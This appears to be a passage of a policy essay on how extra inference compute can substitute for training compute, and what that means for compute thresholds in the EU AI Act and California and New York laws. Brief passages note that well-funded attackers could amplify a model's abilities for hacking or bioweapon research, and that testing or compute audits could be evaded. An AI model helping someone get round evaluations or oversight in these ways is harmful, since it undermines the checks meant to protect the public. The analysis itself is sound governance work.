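### Is inference a lasting cost?

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord argued that reasoning models made progress more expensive than their training costs suggest, because every use of them takes more inference. He estimated that reasoning training added only about 1% to the cost of training the first such models, and that most of their improvement depended on using about 30 times as much inference compute.

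More RL can reduce the number of tokens a model needs, but Ord found this inefficient. In OpenAI's charts, 100 times more inference compute raised o1's accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more RL compute. Early increases in RL added little to total training compute because RL was a tiny part of it. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

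Ord then compared RL with pre-training, taking from both Jones and the 2023 analysis that 1,000 times more inference is equivalent to 100 times more training. Repeated sampling with expensive verification gives a similar figure of about 800 times more inference, although that technique spans only a tenfold reduction in training. Jones's experiments with Hex give a much lower figure. There, 15 times more inference is equivalent to 10 times more training, so 225 times more is equivalent to 100 times more training. This changes Ord's conclusion considerably, because he doubles the orders of magnitude to convert inference into RL. A hundredfold increase in pre-training would be worth a millionfold increase in RL by his figure, but about a 50,000-fold increase by Jones's.

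Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by roughly 5 to 10 times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the cost of running Artificial Analysis's set of benchmarks fell by a median of 73-fold a year, but other ways of averaging the data gave anything from 27-fold to 32,000-fold.

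Epoch AI also doubted that Ord's rate for RL would last. The rate came from a few points on OpenAI's charts, and a better RL algorithm more than doubled the rate of improvement in one experiment at much smaller scale.

Ord and Epoch AI are partly describing different customers. Someone who always wants the best available results has to keep paying for long reasoning, while someone satisfied with last year's results pays much less. Some of the fall in price comes from using more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for inference. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger one's reasoning, which uses compute once and makes every later answer cheaper. Epoch cautioned that distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the cost of real work may be falling more slowly.

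### How forecasters use the estimate

Epoch AI built the 2023 estimate into *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy. It calculates a system's capability as

C_T × ι^(1/m),

where C_T is the compute of the largest training run, ι is the factor by which inference per task increases, and m is the exchange rate, between about 1 and 2. If m is 2, using 100 times more inference makes a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP as capable as one trained with 10³¹. If m is 1, the equivalent is 10³². The uncertainty in the exchange rate therefore amounts to a factor of ten in equivalent training compute. *GATE* also sets a maximum for ι, because a task can be too complex for a model however long it runs. Up to that maximum the rate stays constant, whereas Villalobos and Atkinson expected it to get worse gradually.

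Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that returns to compute diminish so strongly that models with small budgets will eventually come close to the best ones. In their formula, the part of the loss that more compute can remove is proportional to C^(−0.155). They applied the same formula to inference by treating the 2023 estimate as a one-for-one exchange, in which doubling training and halving inference leaves performance unchanged. That is more favourable to inference than most of the 2023 figures. If it took 1.45 orders of magnitude of inference to replace one of training, the exponent for inference would be 0.107, and a tenfold increase in inference would remove 22% of the reducible loss instead of 30%. A smaller exponent also makes the gap between rich and poor developers close more slowly in their formula, so a worse exchange rate would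 delay the convergence they predict but not prevent it.

For a developer planning how to scale, the limit on useful inference may matter more than the exact rate, and further training can raise that limit. Ord estimated that reasoning training let Claude productively use chains of thought about 30 times longer. Epoch AI pointed out that RL also lets models do tasks they could not have done before with any amount of inference. A developer who stopped increasing training compute could still improve results for a time by using more inference compute on each task, but this would stop working first on the hardest tasks.

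## What does the trade-off mean for laws based on training compute?

Policy proposals at the time of the analysis included a moratorium on training runs above a certain size and a licence for training large models. Villalobos and Atkinson argued that such policies should account for the few users who can run a model with far more inference compute than the public gets. On some tasks, those users would get the abilities of a model trained with up to two orders of magnitude more compute.

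Because of this trade-off, pre-release tests that give a model only the inference compute an ordinary user gets will miss what a determined user could do with more. Testing with much more compute is feasible. For a model of GPT-3's size, 10,000 test questions at 1,000 times the usual compute would take about 1% as much compute as the training run. Giving 300 million daily users 1,000 times the usual compute would take as much compute as 300 training runs every day.

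Tests of this kind also give a partial preview of the next generation's abilities, since training compute grows by about 2 OOM per generation. Snell and colleagues found that extra inference helps least on the hardest problems, so a larger model may have abilities that no amount of inference would bring out in its predecessor. If the amplified model can do something dangerous, the next model probably can too, but failing to find a dangerous ability is much weaker evidence that the next model will lack it.

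### What the thresholds count

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to belong to the stricter "systemic risk" class if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. These state laws, along with one in Illinois, mainly require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

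None of these thresholds counts the compute used to answer customers' questions, but some inference during development does count. Recital 111 of the EU Act counts all computation meant to improve a model before deployment, explicitly including synthetic data generation, in which one model writes training data for another. California's definition covers the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers, so the inference it involves presumably counts too. The definition does not mention synthetic data.

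Whether rejected synthetic data counts can decide whether a model exceeds the EU threshold. Generating a trillion tokens of training data with a 100-billion-parameter model takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2% of the threshold. If the developer generates 100 candidates for each one it keeps, and all of them count, the total is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold. Such questions hardly mattered when legislators drafted the EU Act, because pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns that rules now often leave out synthetic data, distillation and reasoning training, although these can use a lot of compute and make models much more capable.

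CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the California and New York laws place duties only on developers, while SB 1047, an earlier California bill that failed, would also have covered compute providers. A customer who runs an existing model at 1,000 times the usual inference compute has not developed a model, so has no duties under either law.

### A model just under the line

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold, and a customer gives it 1.5 OOM more inference compute per task than usual. If the trade-off is the same as AlphaCode's, this replaces up to 1 OOM of training compute, so on suitable tasks the model would perform like one trained with up to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nine times the threshold. A more careful estimate is about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the AlphaCode figure compares the small model's inference compute with that of the larger model,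 which already uses more compute per token.

The same chips can now handle only about 1/32 as many tasks, so a cluster that served a million tasks a day would serve about 32,000. AlphaCode's results suggest that going from 1,000 samples per problem to 32,000 would raise its solve rate from 17% to about 26%. For a task such as working out where a photograph was taken, the extra compute might give the customer almost no benefit.

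A business with millions of users would rarely use far more inference compute to make up for less training. Someone who needs only one success might, such as a hacker who can see whether an attack worked. At the 2023 analysis's rate for tasks with easily verified solutions, using a million times the usual inference compute per task (6 OOM more) would bring the example model to the level of one trained with almost 10²⁸ FLOP. That much compute is expensive, so the danger comes from a few well-funded attackers rather than ordinary users.

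### Inference at deployment and inference in training

Toby Ord has given the fullest account of how this trade-off affects AI governance, first in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and then in a revised technical report. The effects depend on whether developers spend the extra inference compute each time someone uses the deployed model, or during training to produce better data for the next model.

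Inference at deployment weakens the link between a model's training compute and its abilities. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. This follows from the Forethought essay's rule of thumb that each OOM of inference is worth 0.7 OOM of pre-training. It is an optimistic case, at the very top of the 2023 range for combined techniques. Ord accepts that current methods often reach a plateau, but notes that OpenAI's o3 model used 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model in one set of tests. He thought that deep research, an OpenAI product built on o3, might already outperform a system pre-trained with 10²⁶ FLOP despite being trained with less compute than that.

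Needing a lot of inference compute for each task also limits how widely a new ability can be used. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model can run millions of copies of it. If each task takes 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. The first systems to match human workers could cost more than the workers, which would limit their use and give researchers and governments some time to study them.

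The same costs make open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, less useful and less dangerous at large scale, because every user has to pay for the inference. They also reduce the incentive to steal a closed model's weights. But Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, makes an exception for people who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding out how to make a biological weapon. Extra inference makes more models capable enough for that purpose, and the developer of an openly released model can't limit how much inference anyone uses.

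Inference during training has almost the opposite effect. Ord's main example is DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero. Its network started with random play and used tree search to find better moves than it could without search. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves selected by search, then repeated the cycle with the improved network for 40 days. The final program had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Without any search, the network still scored 3,055, the level of a human professional, because it had learned part of what the search had found and could use it without extra compute.

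If the same loop works for language models, the resulting model takes little compute to run. Developers can serve as many copies as before, and an open release gives users the model's full ability. Ord is unsure whether it will work, because progress might stop after a few rounds or be limited to fields like mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

The problem for thresholds is then mostly timing. Ord expects this inference to count towards the EU threshold, but the Act's duties begin only when a developer places the model on the EU market. A company could improve its best model several times before anyone outside knew. California's SB 53 narrows this gap by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Distillation is another problem, because a small model can gain some of a large model's abilities while its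 own training compute stays below the threshold.

### Why training compute still sets a limit

Ord's view softened during 2025. In February he wrote of "breaking" the strategy of governing AI by compute thresholds, and in October of complicating it. In October he also gave reasons to keep the thresholds. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be those trained with the most compute.

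Ruiloba Portilla likewise concludes from the benchmark data that the amount of training limits how much inference can add, although newer models have raised that limit.

How much the trade-off matters depends on what a threshold is for. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend thresholds as a first filter. Crossing the threshold would trigger notification, evaluation and risk assessment, and the results would determine what safeguards a model needs. They also want regulators to update the threshold and add other measures. A filter can pick out the models most worth examining as long as more training compute generally means more capability, and extra inference compute mostly preserves that order. The trade-off is a bigger problem for a rule that treats every model below the threshold as safe, because what such a model can do depends on how much inference compute its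 user applies.

If inference were the only complication, regulators could allow for it by building a margin into the threshold. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers most of the models that 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference compute could raise to the performance of a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Regulators would need to revise the margin when new techniques extended the trade-off, but not every year.

### Algorithmic progress and the 10²⁶ line

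Better training methods are harder to account for. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also wrote that outside estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high, and that the growth in capabilities in recent years had come mostly from algorithmic progress.

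The next day, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification from social media in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there pointed out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. Even so, a model under 10²⁶ FLOP is not a frontier model under California's definition, however capable it is. The disclosure gives no lower bound, so it doesn't show how many of these models would also fall below the EU threshold.

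Inference and algorithmic progress both let a model with less training compute do more, but they work differently:

| | More inference per task | Better training methods |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Whoever runs the model, on every task | The developer, mostly once |
| Tasks that benefit | Mainly those with long reasoning or answers that are easy to check | Most tasks |
| Number of copies the same chips can run | Falls | Stays the same or rises |
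| Effect on a fixed threshold | Lowers the compute needed by a limited amount | Lowers it further each year |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months and less than 3 × 10²⁴ in two years. Extra inference gives a similar tenfold reduction in training compute on suitable tasks, but the trade-off then reaches its limits.

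Separating algorithmic progress from added inference compute requires holding one of them constant. Pre-training loss holds inference at deployment constant, because developers measure it before any reinforcement learning and it involves no long reasoning. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, which falls over time. Long answers to users cannot explain that fall, but better synthetic data might, and producing that data takes inference. The two are harder to separate in benchmark scores, because reasoning training is itself an algorithmic advance and its main effect is to make extra inference more useful.

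Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements to pre-training used in two leading open models and estimated the compute needed to develop each. He concluded that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. This conclusion worries supporters of international agreements that rely on finding and monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN argued that if frontier models need less compute than outsiders assumed, smaller clusters that nobody monitors become dangerous sooner.

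### The dispute over a 10²⁵ cutoff

One response is to lower the compute threshold at which a law applies. After Amodei called for federal legislation in November 2026, David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, objected to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Sacks argued that leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, so the cutoff would reach developers whose models use a hundredth as much training compute. Large companies could absorb the cost of complying more easily than small ones, which would give them an advantage.

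Kaplan's disclosure, published four days after Sacks spoke, weakens the first half of that argument. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, they used less than ten times the proposed cutoff of 10²⁵, and a much higher cutoff would miss some of the best models in the world. The trade-off with inference is another reason for a lower cutoff.

The concern about cost is stronger. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI projected more than 200 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2030. Both forecasts rely on outside estimates of training compute, so the true numbers may be lower if other developers' models have also used less than estimated. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would still roughly double the number of models covered by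 the end of 2028, and many of the additional models would be far from the frontier by then. A revenue test like California's would exempt small companies from the heaviest duties, even if they had a dangerous model.

Sacks would rather have no approval regime. In September, he said that product liability should discipline AI companies instead, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). An advantage of liability is that it applies whether an ability came from training or inference. But it generally applies after the harm, so it is a poor fit for the catastrophic risks that frontier laws are meant to prevent.

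### Measuring capability or governing inference

A regulator could base its threshold on tests of what models can do. The EU can already place a model in the systemic-risk class because of its capabilities, whatever its training compute, while Ord notes that California's law does not allow this. A capability test needs a stated inference budget, since the same model can pass or fail depending on how long it works. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models requires developers to take inference compute into account. A developer can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, but can only test the model once some of the training is done.

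Adding inference to the compute threshold would be harder. The Forethought essay objects that existing rules regulate dangerous objects, whereas a limit on inference would regulate how people use them. A company that hosts its own model can see and restrict how much compute each customer uses, but nobody can do this for a downloaded model. Inference is also harder to monitor than training because it need not run in one large data centre. Ord considered a compromise with two thresholds, 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training for any model and something like 10²⁴ for models whose later training prepares them for heavy inference. He thought this would complicate the rules and make the boundary less clear. Nearly every new model can now reason at length, so the lower threshold would soon make the higher one irrelevant.

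The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has proposed much lower limits. As Ruiloba Portilla describes it, the plan would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and oversight above 10²². A separate ban on post-training above 10²³ FLOP would restrict the stage at which models learn to use long reasoning. The lowest of these limits leaves a wide margin for gains from extra inference compute, but it would also bring a great deal of ordinary research under supervision.

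California's AI laws may come to depend less on a training-compute threshold. Under recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors, which would be the result of Ord's loop of inference and training.

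Other proposals would track how companies divide their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report three things, including compute allocation. Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes that each company log all its chip-hours by purpose, with separate entries for research, internal inference and serving customers. In its example of slowing AI development, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

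The trade-off implies that some of the compute moved to customers could still raise performance, because more could be used on each task, though the training already done would limit the gain. Internal inference is harder to classify, since the same model on the same chips might be used to answer staff emails or to do research for its successor. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method would fail if companies tried to cheat, but estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.
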